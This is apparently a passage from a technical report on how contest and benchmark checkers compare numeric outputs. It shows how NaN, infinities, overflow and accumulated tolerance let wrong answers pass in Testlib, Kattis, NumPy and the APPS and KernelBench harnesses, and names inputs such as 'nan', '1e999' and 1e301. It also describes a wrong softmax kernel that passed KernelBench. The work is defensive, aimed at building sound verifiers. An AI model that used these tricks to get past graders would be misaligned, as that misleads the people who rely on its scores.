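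Two different integers are always at least 1 apart, so an absolute limit below 1 can distinguish them, but only if the checker can store both exactly. CCFlows compares each pair of outputs first as text and then as integers, but if the integers differ, it compares them as floating-point numbers instead of rejecting. Above 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15), doubles skip some integers. Near 10^18 they are 128 apart, and every integer from 10^18 − 64 to 10^18 + 64 rounds to 10^18. The checker therefore computes a difference of 0 between any two of these 129 integers and accepts one in place of the other.

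The same code can misjudge answers that aren't numbers. If a problem asks for a string of 30 ones and zeros, Python reads the answer as a 30-digit decimal number. Doubles of that size are about 1.8 × 10^13 apart, so rounding nearly always erases a change to any of the last twelve characters, and the checker accepts the wrong string.

### Infinite submissions

If the scale depends only on j and j is finite, an infinite submission fails because the error |∞ − j| is infinite and exceeds the finite limit ε|j|. But some formulas include p in the scale, usually so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the two numbers. Barker lists four common scales: one of the two values, the larger, the smaller and the mean. The table shows what happens to each when p is infinite and j is finite.

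| Scale | Product form: ∞ ≤ ε · scale | Quotient form: ∞ / scale ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|
| \|j\| | false, reject | ∞ ≤ ε is false, reject |
| min(\|p\|, \|j\|) | false, reject | ∞ ≤ ε is false, reject |
| max(\|p\|, \|j\|) | ∞ ≤ ∞ is **true, accept** | NaN ≤ ε is false, reject |
| \|p + j\| / 2 | ∞ ≤ ∞ is **true, accept** | NaN ≤ ε is false, reject |

With max(|p|, |j|) as the scale, an infinite submitted answer makes both sides of the product form infinite. Infinity is less than or equal to itself, so the checker accepts "inf" and "-inf" for every reference answer. Writing the comparison as an accept-if test does not help, because no NaN is involved and the comparison is true.

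In the quotient form, ∞/∞ gives NaN. An accept-if test rejects it, while a reject-if test accepts it for the reason given in the previous section. Hackage's documentation for the Haskell library *Numeric.MathFunctions.Comparison* describes a relativeError function that divides by the larger value and returns NaN if either argument is infinite. The library's own closeness test returns False in that case, but a programmer who calls relativeError directly and rejects only results above the tolerance would accept the NaN.

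Testing with finite numbers is unlikely to uncover any of this. Barker calculates that the limits based on the larger and the smaller value differ by at most ε² times the larger value. For answers around 10^9 and ε = 10^-6, that is 0.001 out of a limit of 1,000. Infinity is the only enormous value of p that passes, since for ε below 1 and a positive j, any finite p that satisfies |p − j| ≤ ε|p| is at most j/(1 − ε).

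Published formulas don't always carry their conditions along with them. Alexander Belopolsky, whom D'Aprano (2015), in the mailing-list thread *PEP 485*, quotes, gives the version with the larger value as the definition of equality in the programming language APL, but specifically for finite x and y. Barker's proposal says that infinity is close only to itself, and prints this formula for the function:

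```
abs(a-b) <= max(rel_tol * max(abs(a), abs(b)), abs_tol)
```

The formula alone is true when a is infinite and b is 5. Barker says that it leaves out error checking, and a working implementation has to handle infinities before this line. PETSc's *mathclose.c*, a C version from a scientific computing library, tests for special values first. A checker that uses only this line accepts infinity as the answer to any problem.

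The order of arguments can cause the same failure. NumPy's assert_allclose scales its relative tolerance by the magnitude of its second argument, the desired value. If a programmer writes a similar function but passes the submission p second, the function scales the tolerance by |p|, so an infinite p makes the limit infinite.

Python's float function returns infinity for the strings "inf" and "1e999", and also for a string containing a 1 followed by 400 zeros. A filter that allows only digits in submissions would block the first two but pass the third.

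Some checkers measure the distance between two values in units in the last place (ULPs), where one ULP is the step from one representable number to the next. In Catch2, a C++ testing framework, the largest finite double is one ULP from infinity, so a tolerance of one ULP treats them as equal. Few problems have an answer that large. Catch2 handles NaN more safely by treating it as infinitely far from every value.

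Boost's relative_difference function returns the largest finite number when one value is finite and the other is infinite, and 0 when both are infinities of the same sign. Neither return value is NaN or infinite, so accept-if and reject-if tests give the same result.

A guard for special values can introduce its own error. *testtool.h* (Johnson and Wuttke, 2013), part of the tests for a library of error functions, sets the relative error to 0 whenever both values are non-finite, so NaN matches infinity and infinity matches minus infinity.

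### Infinite references

The reference answer can overflow too. Suppose the task is to compute n! with a relative error of at most 10^-6, and the jury's program uses doubles. The value of 170!, about 7.3 × 10^306, fits in a double, but 171! overflows, so the reference file contains "inf" for every n ≥ 171. The table shows the verdicts of an accept-if test when j is +∞.

| p | Absolute rule | Relative, either and sum rules | Either rule as a quotient |
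|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | reject | **accept** | reject |
| −∞ | reject | **accept** | reject |
| +∞ | reject | reject | reject |

For p = 5, the error and ε|j| are both infinite, and ∞ ≤ ∞ is true, so the answer passes, as does every other finite answer. Only +∞ fails, even though it matches the reference, because ∞ − ∞ is NaN. The absolute rule and the quotient reject all answers, which at least prompts complaints. But if the author wrote the quotient as a reject-if test, it accepts all three.

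Overflow is more common in code for AI models, which often uses 16-bit numbers. The largest finite value in the standard half-precision format is 65,504, so squaring 300 gives infinity.

Libraries usually handle matching infinities separately so that a correct infinite result doesn't fail. For example, Data APIs' *array_api_extra.isclose* treats infinities as equal if they have the same position and sign in both arrays. This rule works when the result is actually infinite, but not when infinity stands for a number too large to store. The texts 1e400 and 1e500 both become +∞, so a checker with this rule accepts either for the other, although 1e500 is 10^100 times larger.

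BluoCaroot (2024) describes what looks like this failure in *problem with testlib.h readDouble*. BluoCaroot noticed that a Testlib checker with a relative tolerance of 10^-9 accepted wrong answers whenever the output was too large for a double, and so did a version that converted the numbers to a longer format. A longer format only raises the size at which numbers overflow, and it doesn't help if any step still stores them as doubles.

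A smaller ε won't fix any of these cases, since ε · ∞ is infinite for every positive ε. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) similarly argues that a kernel that returns a finite value where the reference returns NaN is wrong under any tolerance. It proposes checking how non-finite values propagate as a separate requirement. This makes sense for kernels, because infinity and NaN can be correct outputs. In a contest, an infinite reference answer more often means that the jury's program has a bug.

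### How tolerance adds up

Small errors allowed in each number of an output can add up to a much larger error in the total. If 1,000 probabilities should add up to 1 and each may be off by 10^-6, the sum may be off by 0.001. In KernelBench's softmax problem, each row has 393,216 entries with an allowed error of about 0.01 each, so a row that should total 1 can total more than 3,900 and still be within the limits.

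The second wrong kernel that Agarwal and colleagues found passed for this reason. It applied the softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries instead of to whole rows. Each chunk added up to 1, so each row added up to 384, and a typical entry was 384 times too large. But that entry differed from the correct value by only about 0.001, and KernelBench accepted every entry. The kernel scored 1.741 times the baseline speed, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. A test that each row adds up to 1 would have caught the error.

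Averaging can also hide an error in a single value. If a checker limits the mean error of 1,000 values to 10^-6, one value can be off by 0.001 as long as the others are exact.

When an answer is a construction that must meet many constraints, a contestant can gain a better score by using the tolerance on each one. Suppose the task is to place as many segments of length 1 as possible on a line of length n without overlaps. The checker accepts an overlap of up to ε between neighbours and an overhang of up to ε at each end. With m segments there are m − 1 overlaps and two overhangs, so the checker can accept m segments if m ≤ n + (m + 1)ε. With ε = 10^-6 and a line of length 1,000,000, this allows 1,000,001 segments, one more than fit without overlaps or overhangs.

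With 1,000 segments there is no room for another, but if the score is the total length and the contestant chooses the segment lengths, the score can exceed the true maximum by 0.001. An optimiser will normally find that extra length, because it searches right up to the limits the checker enforces. An apparent record that beats the previous one by less than the accumulated tolerance may therefore not be an improvement. This matters in circle packing, where systems compete over small differences in score.

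Linear optimisation has a general formula for the gain. If the checker relaxes every constraint by a small ε, the best score improves by about

ε(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ),

where λᵢ is the improvement in the best score for each unit by which constraint i is relaxed. In the segment problem with total length as the score, every λ is 1 and there are m + 1 constraints. But the number of constraints isn't decisive. A single constraint with λ = 1,000,000 turns a tolerance of 10^-6 into a whole point.

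The effect of a tolerance also depends on which quantity it applies to. To avoid a square root, a checker may test whether two points coincide by comparing their squared distance with ε. With ε = 10^-6, this accepts points that are 0.001 apart, a thousand times further than the checker's author probably intended. When the points should be 1,000 apart, applying the same tolerance to the squared distance is too strict. An error of δ in the distance changes the square by about 2,000δ, so the checker rejects any error above 5 × 10^-10.

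Correct programs also accumulate error, so an author can tighten the tolerance only so far. *MKEvolve* (2026), a system for generating kernels, tested KernelBench's type of check on two chains of operations from language models and found that every fixed tolerance either rejected correct outputs or missed bugs. One of the bugs left out the final step, adding the original input. The error of correct kernels also grew with matrix size, so a tolerance that suits a small test may be wrong for a large one.

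*MKEvolve* checks the result of each operation in the chain instead. It runs a correct version 20 times and sets each operation's limit at the largest observed error plus three standard deviations. Checking each operation keeps errors from building up before they are measured, but it requires the submission to expose its intermediate results, and fast kernels often gain their speed by not producing any. The largest speedup that Agarwal and colleagues verified, 6.9 times the baseline, came from a kernel that combined eight table lookups and wrote the final output directly.

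## What the source code of existing checkers does

Most problem setters take their numeric comparison from a library or template, so a few lines of shared code determine how the checkers for many problems treat NaN and infinity. We can learn from that code which wrong outputs could pass, but not whether anyone has exploited this.

The best-known library is Testlib, a single C++ header file by Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces. He writes in a post that the competitions using it include all Codeforces rounds, the International Olympiad in Informatics and ICPC regional contests.

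### Testlib's doubleCompare

The University of Waterloo keeps a copy of Testlib for its own contests, marked version 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT, with a copyright notice that runs to 2022. Its main comparison function, doubleCompare, takes a reference answer j, a submitted value p and a tolerance ε. It stops at the first of these steps that gives a verdict:

1. If j is NaN, accept p only if it is also NaN.
2. If j is infinite, accept p only if it is an infinity of the same sign.
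3. If p is NaN or infinite, reject.
4. If |p − j| ≤ ε, accept.
5. Accept if p lies between j(1 − ε) and j(1 + ε), and otherwise reject.

This table traces some values with ε = 10^-6.

| j | p | Deciding step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN | NaN | 1 | accept |
| NaN | 5 | 1 | reject |
| +∞ | −∞ | 2 | reject |
| 10^305 | 10^301 | 2 | **accept** |
| 5 | NaN | 3 | reject |
| 5 | +∞ | 3 | reject |
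| 5 | 5.0000005 | 4 | accept |
| 10^9 | 1,000,000,500 | 5 | accept |

Steps 4 and 5 are accept-if tests, so a NaN would fail them even without step 3. Step 5 multiplies instead of dividing, which avoids 0/0 when j is zero. When j is negative, the two products are in reverse order, so the function sorts them before comparing.

The function accepts 10^301 for 10^305 because Testlib counts every number above 10^300 or below −10^300 as infinite. This cut-off leaves enough room below the largest double that the arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 can't overflow for any sensible tolerance. But it makes the factorial problem from the previous section slightly worse. There, the jury's answers overflowed from 171! on. With Testlib, a program that prints 1e301 passes every test from 167! up, because 167! is about 1.5 × 10^300.

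Before the first step, doubleCompare adds 10^-15 to the tolerance to allow for rounding. Step 5 multiplies the tolerance by j, so the allowance grows with the reference answer. For a reference of 331997010.5, the number in maroonrk's false reject, it raises the upper limit by about 3.3 × 10^-7, more than five times the gap between neighbouring doubles there. The older line that maroonrk quotes added a fixed 10^-15 to the limit. The one visible side effect of the current method is that a tolerance of 0 doesn't require an exact match. With ε = 0, the function still accepts an output of 0 when the reference is 10^-20.

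Testlib treats a value as NaN if it passes either of two tests. The first copies the value into a variable marked volatile, which forces the compiler to fetch it from memory each time, so the compiler can't assume that x != x is false. The test then checks that the copy is unequal to itself and neither above nor below 1. The second test copies the value's 64 bits into an integer and compares them with hexadecimal FFF8000000000000, the NaN that PC processors normally produce for operations such as 0/0. It then flips the value's sign and compares again.

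The second test is useful if somebody compiles the checker with -ffast-math, because the comparisons in the first test may then give the wrong result. But it recognises only one bit pattern and its negative, out of about 9 × 10^15 that represent NaN. Testing the exponent and fraction bits would catch every NaN.

### Testlib's number parser

Checkers that use Testlib read numbers from the contestant's output with its readDouble function. The function's parser accepts only digits, points, plus and minus signs, and the letter e in either case, so "nan" and "inf" get the verdict "wrong output format". The text must also contain at least one digit, and no more than one point and one e. The parser then converts the text with C's sscanf function and rejects it if any characters are left over or the result is NaN.

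The parser doesn't test for infinity, so it reads 1e999 as +∞. If the checker passes this to doubleCompare with an ordinary reference, step 3 rejects it. A checker that does its own arithmetic lacks this protection. For example, a problem might list pairs of points and ask for coordinates that put each pair exactly 1 apart. The checker reads the coordinates with readDouble and rejects if any distance differs from 1 by more than ε. If a contestant prints 1e999 for every coordinate, the checker computes ∞ − ∞ for each pair, gets NaN and accepts, even if no correct arrangement exists. Reading with limits, as in readDouble(-1e6, 1e6), would have rejected the infinity.

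Testlib's readStrictDouble rejects infinities, but it is meant for validators, the programs that check test data before a contest. It also rejects exponents, leading plus signs and unnecessary leading zeros. A contestant might reasonably print any of these, so using it in a checker would cause false rejects.

The jury's answer file goes through the same parser as the contestant's output, so it can't introduce a NaN either. Step 1 of doubleCompare therefore matters only when a checker computes the reference value itself. For example, a checker might use the same function to calculate the objective value of the jury's construction and the contestant's. If that function returns NaN for both, doubleCompare reports a match.

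Some of Testlib's other code relies on the parser to keep out NaN. The library comes with ready-made checkers for absolute and absolute-or-relative error, according to a comment under TranThuyLuc's post. The simplest, `rcmp.cpp`, doesn't call `doubleCompare`. It rejects an answer if `fabs(ja - pa) > EPS + 1E-15`, so it would accept any NaN that reached it.

The function doubleDelta, which calculates the error shown in the checker's message, isn't safe to use for the verdict. If j is infinite and p is 5, the absolute error is infinite and the relative error is ∞/∞, which is NaN. doubleDelta passes both to Testlib's own minimum function, which returns the NaN. A checker that rejects when doubleDelta exceeds the tolerance would therefore accept the 5.

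Scoring has a similar gap. A Testlib checker can award points instead of a plain verdict. Before writing the points to an XML report, Testlib checks that they are not positive infinity, but it doesn't check for NaN. A scoring formula that computes 0/0 therefore puts "nan" or "-nan" in the report, which the contest system then has to interpret.

### The stored copy and the official version

Waterloo's copy also has doubleCompareRel, which applies only the relative limit, and doubleCompareAbs, which applies only the absolute limit. Both handle NaN and infinity exactly as doubleCompare does. One of the university's checkers calls both, with a relative limit of 10^-6 and an absolute limit of 0.1, and accepts a number that passes either. A checker can't set the two limits separately with doubleCompare.

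The absolute limit is the looser of the two for every answer up to 100,000. If a problem asked for a probability, this checker would accept 0.95 when the correct answer was 0.87, and it would accept 0 for any correct answer up to 0.1. That tolerance may be reasonable for the problem the checker was written for, but the checker would be a bad one to copy for other problems.

The two functions are probably a local addition. Testlib's header lists features added over the years but not these two, and doubleCompareAbs has a line indented with a tab among lines indented with spaces. However, anyone who distributes a modified version is asked in the licence to say so, and the header has no such notice. The copy is also out of date, since a package recipe on the code-hosting site Tangled fetches version 0.9.41 from Mirzayanov's repository. An author should check which functions a copy of testlib.h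 contains before relying on a description of the official one.

### Templates for other judges

OI Wiki's *Special Judge*, a page in a Chinese guide to competitive programming last updated on 7 January 2026, has eleven checker templates, one for Testlib and ten for particular judging systems. It warns that a badly written test can accept a program that prints NaN. All eleven templates use an accept-if test:

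```
if (abs(pans - jans) < 1e-3)
```

This rejects NaN as long as abs is the floating-point version. The ten templates without Testlib include only cmath and cstdio and call abs without the std:: prefix. With GCC, that call can use C's integer abs, in which case the program would convert the difference to an integer first. A difference of 0.7 would become 0, and the checker would accept any answer less than 1 away from the reference instead of less than 0.001.

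NaN could pass too. On a PC, converting NaN or infinity to an integer normally gives −2,147,483,648. Its absolute value is too large for an int, so abs usually returns the same negative number, which is less than 0.001. The C++ standard defines neither result, and an optimising compiler may make the checker reject the answer instead. Using std::abs or fabs avoids the problem.

Nine of the ten templates also ignore whether the read succeeded. If a contestant prints nothing, the variable `pans` keeps whatever value was already in memory, and the checker compares that with the reference. Only the template for HDOJ, a Chinese online judge, checks that `scanf` read one number. The text above the code includes advice to make this check, but people tend to copy only the code.

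### The ICPC and Kattis format

Many ICPC contests distribute their problems in a common format. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) specifies a default output validator, which is its term for a checker. This validator splits both files into tokens, meaning pieces of text separated by spaces or line breaks, and compares them in order. Three options set the tolerance:

- float_relative_tolerance sets a relative limit.
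- float_absolute_tolerance sets an absolute limit.
- float_tolerance sets both to the same value.

If a problem sets both limits, a token passes if it meets either one. If the problem sets neither, numbers must match as text. According to OI Wiki, the default comparer in DOMjudge, a system for running contests, takes the same float_tolerance option.

The rules for the default validator don't mention NaN or infinity. Under these rules, a number is accepted if it is "within" the tolerance. A NaN isn't within any tolerance, so a programmer who translates the rule literally will write a test that accepts an answer if its error is at most the tolerance, which rejects NaN. But a test that rejects an answer if its error exceeds the tolerance seems equally faithful to the specification, and it accepts NaN. If the reference answer j is infinite, the verdict depends on whether the code multiplies or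 divides by |j|, which the specification doesn't specify either.

It is also unclear which tokens count as numbers. The validator must accept any valid formatting, so 3.14000000e-2 matches 0.0314. The legacy version of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* requires floating-point numbers to follow the character sequences in IEEE 754-2008, which include "inf" and "nan". An integer such as 1000000 is also a valid way to write a floating-point number, so if a problem asks for a count followed by an average, an implementation may apply the average's tolerance to the count. Kattis' *Changelog* lists a newer version of the format, 2025-09.

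The format defends well against accidental accepts. A validator must exit with code 42 to accept and 43 to reject, and any other code means the validator failed. Some OI Wiki templates, such as the one for HUSTOJ, use 0 to accept. A C++ program also returns 0 if it reaches the end of main without a return statement, so a careless edit to that template could make it accept everything. Testlib uses 0 too, but it detects when a checker ends without giving a verdict.

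### Two smaller tools

The float_judge function in Clicoder's *Method* documentation is a reject-if test in Ruby. It pairs up the numbers in two files and returns false if any difference is at least the tolerance, and true otherwise.

Ruby's to_f method reads "nan", "inf" or any other word as 0, so printing "nan" doesn't produce a NaN here. The function wrongly accepts these words when the right answer is close to 0, but rejects them otherwise. The same comparison in Python, with float in place of to_f, would accept "nan" for every answer.

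When pairing numbers, the function goes through those in the first file and ignores any extra ones in the second. If the first file is empty, it compares nothing and returns true. A caller who passes the submission first would therefore accept an empty output for every problem.

Version 0.4.0 of Nugine's *ojcmp*, a command-line comparer for online judges, has separate subcommands for floating-point, normal and strict comparison, so a problem setter has to choose floating-point comparison explicitly.

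### Library functions and their defaults

People who write verifiers in Python usually call a general library function, and the standard one is math.isclose. Its relative tolerance applies to the larger of the two values, according to the explanation in joythief, a Python testing library that uses it. That scale can let infinity through, as the previous section showed. Python's code avoids this by returning true if the values are equal, then false if either is infinite, before it compares their difference with the limits. That comparison is in accept-if form, so NaN fails.

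NumPy's isclose and allclose use the sum rule. They match an infinity only with an infinity of the same sign, and they reject NaN unless the caller sets equal_nan to true. In assert_allclose, equal_nan is true by default. That default makes sense when a programmer expects certain entries to be NaN. In a verifier, though, a bug in the reference program could put a NaN in the expected output, and then only a submission that also returns NaN would pass.

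The functions have very different default tolerances.

| Function | Relative tolerance | Absolute tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Python math.isclose | 10^-9 | 0 |
| NumPy isclose and allclose | 10^-5 | 10^-8 |
| NumPy assert_allclose | 10^-7 | 0 |
| Perl Test2::Compare::Float | none | 10^-8 |

The Perl figure is from Perldoc's page for *Test2::Compare::Float*, version 1.302219. The module lets the caller set a tolerance or a number of decimal places, but not both.

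Replacing math.isclose with allclose makes the default relative tolerance 10,000 times looser, despite their similar names. When the reference is 0, math.isclose by default accepts only an exact 0, while allclose accepts anything within 10^-8 of it. A verifier should set both the relative and absolute tolerances explicitly, because the libraries' defaults weren't chosen for the precision its problem needs.

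Boost's testing library lets the programmer set a tolerance for a whole test or for a single assertion. In Boost's example, 10 and 10.0000001 count as equal under the test's tolerance of 0.00001, but an assertion with a tolerance of 0 fails. Boost's relative_difference function treats a NaN like a mismatched infinity, so both forms of test reject it.

### Grading code for language models

APPS is a 2021 benchmark of 10,000 coding problems, and other projects have reused its grading code. The code first compares the output with the reference as text. If they differ and every line contains a single number, it converts both to floating point and calls NumPy's allclose with the default tolerances. An output of NaN or infinity fails this comparison when the reference is finite.

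The harness also applies its relative tolerance of 10^-5 to integers, so an error of 1 passes once the correct answer reaches 100,000. Many contest problems ask for a count modulo 998,244,353, and for an answer near the top of that range the harness accepts 19,965 different integers. The CCFlows code has the same kind of fallback, but it uses an absolute limit, which is less harmful.

If allclose also fails, the APPS code turns each line into a set of numbers rounded to three decimals and compares again. A set has no order and no repeats, so "3 1 2" matches "1 2 3". In a problem that asks for a sorted list on one line, a program could print the list unsorted and pass. These fallbacks presumably exist to reduce the number of correct answers rejected over formatting, since most APPS problems have no checker of their own. But an output needs to satisfy only one of them, so each adds another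 way for a wrong answer to pass.

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects new contest problems over time, started from a version of this code and later dropped the tolerance. It now compares lines as text and then compares their tokens as Python Decimal values, which must be exactly equal. According to a comment in the code, the reason is that np.isclose treats 50000000000000000 and 50000000000000001 as the same number. 1e400 and 1e999 also remain distinct as Decimal values. However, exact comparison brings back the false rejects described in the first section. These are acceptable in a benchmark with mostly integer and text answers, but not in one with many real-valued problems.

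The Codeforces dataset from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, supplies generated Python checkers for individual problems that have more than one correct output. These can be more accurate than a single rule for all problems, but each checker has its own comparison, so correct NaN handling in one is little evidence of correct handling in another.

### Verdicts compared

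The table shows how the main checkers and functions treat special values. The OI Wiki row applies if `abs` is the floating-point version, and the Kattis row applies if a tolerance is set and the specification is read literally as an accept-if rule.

| Checker or function | p = NaN, j = 5 | p = ∞ or 1e999, j = 5 | p = 5, j = ∞ | p = ∞, j = ∞ | p = NaN, j = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testlib doubleCompare | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept |
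| OI Wiki templates | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Kattis default validator | reject | reject | depends on formula | reject | reject |
| Clicoder float_judge | reject ("nan" becomes 0) | reject | reject | accept | accept (both become 0) |
| Python math.isclose | reject | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| NumPy isclose, allclose | reject | reject | reject | accept | reject by default |
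| NumPy assert_allclose | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept by default |
| Boost relative_difference | reject | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| APPS harness | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept if the text matches |
| LiveCodeBench harness | reject | reject | reject | accept if both are written as infinity | accept if the text matches |

Every function in the table rejects both NaN and infinity when the reference answer is an ordinary number. A checker that calls one of these functions for each number, and accepts only when it returns true, is therefore fairly safe from the simplest attack. The table doesn't cover the code around the call. Testlib's parser still passes infinity to a geometry checker, and taking an average or maximum before the comparison can still hide a NaN.

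The rows differ much more when the reference itself is NaN or infinite. A verifier's author may never notice this while the reference program works, and may get a different verdict after switching libraries. For problems whose answers should always be finite, the simplest policy is to stop with an error when the reference isn't, so that somebody can fix it before it is used for grading. Testlib's parser does this for NaN.

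## Reported failures in programming contests

Few public reports describe contest checkers accepting wrong numbers. OI Wiki warns about printed NaNs but gives no example, and nobody seems to have published a case that names the problem. The existing reports mostly concern very large numbers, bad reference data and answers at the edge of the tolerance.

### Wrong answers that passed

In the clearest false accept, which BluoCaroot posted about in April 2024, the Testlib checker rcmp9 passed wrong answers that were too large for a double. BluoCaroot was still writing the problem in Polygon, the system where authors prepare problems for Codeforces, so the fault was probably found before it affected a contest.

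The behaviour fits doubleCompare, which counts every number above 10^300 as infinite and treats infinities of the same sign as equal. That cut-off may also be why switching to a longer number format didn't help. BluoCaroot had rewritten the comparison functions for that format, but if the new versions kept the cut-off, they still treated both numbers as infinite. The post ends with a request for solutions and doesn't record a fix.

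In a second case, iloventh (2025) reported in *Problem 12552 Froggy Ford SPJ 有误* ("the special judge is faulty") that the online judge QOJ accepted a submission that failed the first test on Codeforces' archive of past contests. The task is to add one stone to a river so that a frog can cross with the shortest possible longest jump. The answer is a position for the stone, so the checker has to compute the longest jump itself.

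iloventh proposed a replacement adapted from the original contest's Java checker. It calculates the longest jump for the jury's stone and for the contestant's, and accepts if the two differ by at most 0.002. If the contestant's jump is shorter by more than that, the checker reports that the jury's answer is wrong. The final comparison is an accept-if test, but the code that keeps the stone inside the river rejects only if a coordinate is too small or too large, so it relies on Testlib's parser to keep out "nan". An infinite coordinate fails the range test.

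The post doesn't show the old checker and has no replies, so it's unclear whether the fault was in a numeric comparison. The two sites might also have different test data.

A Kattis problem with fractional answers had wrong reference data. One contestant's continued-fraction solution failed test 77, and the several other methods they tried, including something close to brute force, gave the same output and were also rejected. Someone else passed with floating-point code that they called "very bad". In a discussion started by xiaowuc1, the group used an accepted solution by jeroenodb to help prove that the test data were wrong, and xiaowuc1 contacted Kattis. A better comparison wouldn't have helped, because the checker was comparing answers with a wrong reference.

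### Testlib's NaN fix

The changelog of Mirzayanov's *testlib.h* (2022) includes the line "Fixed bug with nan in stringToDouble", which is the closest thing to an official record of a NaN failure. The changelog has no dates, but it lists the newest changes first, so the line's position narrows down when the bug was fixed.

The line is directly below an entry about reproducing the random numbers of versions before 0.8.7, so the fix probably dates from around that version. It is older than version 0.9.12, because the functions that MikeMirzayanov's *Releases* page lists as new in 0.9.12 appear higher up in the changelog. It can't be older than 2005, when MikeMirzayanov published the first C++ version of Testlib.

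The function stringToDouble converts the contestant's text to a number. It now rejects the text "nan" and also tests the converted number for NaN. The bug was most likely that these checks were missing or didn't work. If so, a contestant could have got a NaN past rcmp, or any other checker with a reject-if test, by printing "nan".

However, the changelog doesn't record whether this ever happened in a contest, or even whether the bug caused false accepts. By contrast, a later entry about number parsing records that readStrictDouble accepted "-0.00" and cites issue 87, which readers can look up.

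A bug fixed in Testlib can remain in other judging systems because they have their own copies. OI Wiki links to modified versions for SYZOJ 2, Lemon, DOMjudge and Arbiter, and says that the Lemon version is based on an older adaptation. Anyone who runs such a copy can test it by submitting a program that prints "nan".

### A correct answer at the edge of the tolerance

The best-documented numeric bug in Testlib causes checkers to reject answers they should accept. *doubleCompare in testlib.h* (maroonrk, 2021) describes an AtCoder Regular Contest submission that was rejected although its relative error was exactly the permitted 10^-6. The reference answer was 331997010.5, and the contestant printed 331997342.4970105, which is larger by 331.9970105, exactly a millionth of the reference answer.

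Doubles of this size are about 6 × 10^-8 apart, so the computer has to round both the contestant's number and the limit. The table shows the results, assuming that the old code calculated its upper limit as the current code does, by multiplying the reference by 1 + ε.

| Quantity | Value in double precision |
|---|---|
| Contestant's output | 331997342.49701053 |
| Old upper limit, j × (1 + 10^-6) | 331997342.49701047 |
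| Old upper limit plus 10^-15 | 331997342.49701047 |
| Current upper limit, j × (1 + 10^-6 + 10^-15) | 331997342.49701083 |

The output rounds up and the limit rounds down, so the output ends up one double above the limit. The old code's allowance of 10^-15 is about 60 million times smaller than the gap to the next double, so adding it has no effect after rounding.

The allowance had no effect on any limit of 16 or more, let alone on numbers this large. From 16 upwards, neighbouring doubles are at least 3.6 × 10^-15 apart, so adding 10^-15 to one of them doesn't change it.

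maroonrk and colleagues sent a fix, and the reply to maroonrk was "Thanks, I'll merge it". With the current code, which adds the allowance to the tolerance instead, the limit rises by six steps and the output passes.

Few contestants can have lost points to this bug. It requires an output within about one floating-point step of the edge of the accepted range, which would happen roughly once in ten billion answers if errors were spread evenly over that range. The output that exposed the bug matches 1.000001 times the reference in all 16 digits, so the contestant was probably testing the checker deliberately. maroonrk noted that nobody had raised the issue before, despite Testlib's popularity, and hoped that it had never affected anyone.

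Gavin, who was using a homework system with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, found that it marked 1.9603 right and 1.9605 wrong when the correct answer was 1.9604. Someone replied that the stored answer probably wasn't exactly 1.9604, and the arithmetic supports this. In double precision, 1.9605 − 1.9604 and 1.9604 − 1.9603 give the same result, very slightly below 0.0001, so rounding in the subtraction can't explain why the system accepted one answer and rejected the other. A stored answer slightly below 1.9604 would explain the difference.

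### Six digits on Codeforces 1730B

In Codeforces problem 1730B, each person i has a position xᵢ on a line and a delay tᵢ, and the program must find the meeting point x that minimizes the largest value of |x − xᵢ| + tᵢ. In the case that fonmagnus posted, the program found the right point, 40,759,558, but C++ printed only six significant digits, so the checker received 40,759,600.

The relative error is 42 / 40,759,558, or about 1.03 × 10^-6, which is 3% over the limit. The checker rounded it to 0.0000010 in its message, so the reported error looked equal to the limit.

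If the right answer had been 40,759,560, the program would still have printed 40,759,600, but it would have passed because the error of 40 is below the limit of 40.76. Printing an eight-digit whole number with six significant digits rounds it to the nearest hundred. The table shows how many of every 100 consecutive whole numbers would pass after this rounding.

| Size of the right answer | Allowed error | Whole numbers that pass, out of 100 |
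|---|---|---|
| just above 10 million | 10 | 21 |
| just above 20 million | 20 | 41 |
| about 40.76 million | 40.76 | 81 |
| 50 million to 100 million | at least 50 | 100 |

Rounding to the nearest hundred changes an answer by at most 50, so every answer from 50 million to 100 million passes. The same pattern repeats for longer numbers because the rounding error and the tolerance both grow tenfold with each extra digit. If answers are spread evenly between 10 million and 100 million, about 82% pass.

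So whether a program with this fault passes depends on which numbers are in the tests. fonmagnus's program passed two tests and the first 35 numbers of the third before it failed. ycperson later had the same failure, with the same two numbers, in three versions of a solution. After a first attempt to set the precision, the program passed eleven more tests, then failed in a similar way on test 14. The printing statement had the setting after the number, and C++ applies a precision setting only to what it prints afterwards, so probably only the first number in each test still had six digits. Moving the setting in front of the number solved the problem.

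The checker was working correctly here, since accepting 40,759,600 for 40,759,560 would have been correct under its tolerance. One commenter under fonmagnus's post avoided floating-point output by halving an integer and printing ".5" after the result if the original integer was odd.

### Who reports a faulty checker

Most of these reports began with a rejection. On the forum of UVa, another online judge, the user pineapple complained in *10969* that only one user's output counted as completely correct after a rejudge, although the problem statement suggested comparing numbers with a tolerance of 10^-10. In *答案精度是否存在问题* (2025) ("Is there a problem with the precision of the answer?"), a user of Tongji University's judge reported that their output was always off by 10^-7. An administrator replied "fixed" 23 minutes later.

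People discovered the false accepts in other ways. BluoCaroot was testing a checker as a problem author, and iloventh knew of two sites that gave different verdicts on the same code. On Kattis, contestants examined an accepted solution only because solutions they trusted had failed.

The lack of reports of checkers accepting NaN is hard to interpret, because a contestant whose NaN was accepted would probably never notice it. Contestants do print NaN by accident. In *What is 'nan'?*, Night_Lord (2020) asked why NaN had appeared in a failed submission to a Codeforces problem about the expected highest roll of a die, and whether a large power was responsible. That may well have been the cause. For a six-sided die thrown 400 times, a natural formula divides by 6^400, which overflows to infinity. The numerator overflows too, and ∞/∞ is NaN. The checker correctly rejected the submission, which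 led Night_Lord to look for an explanation.

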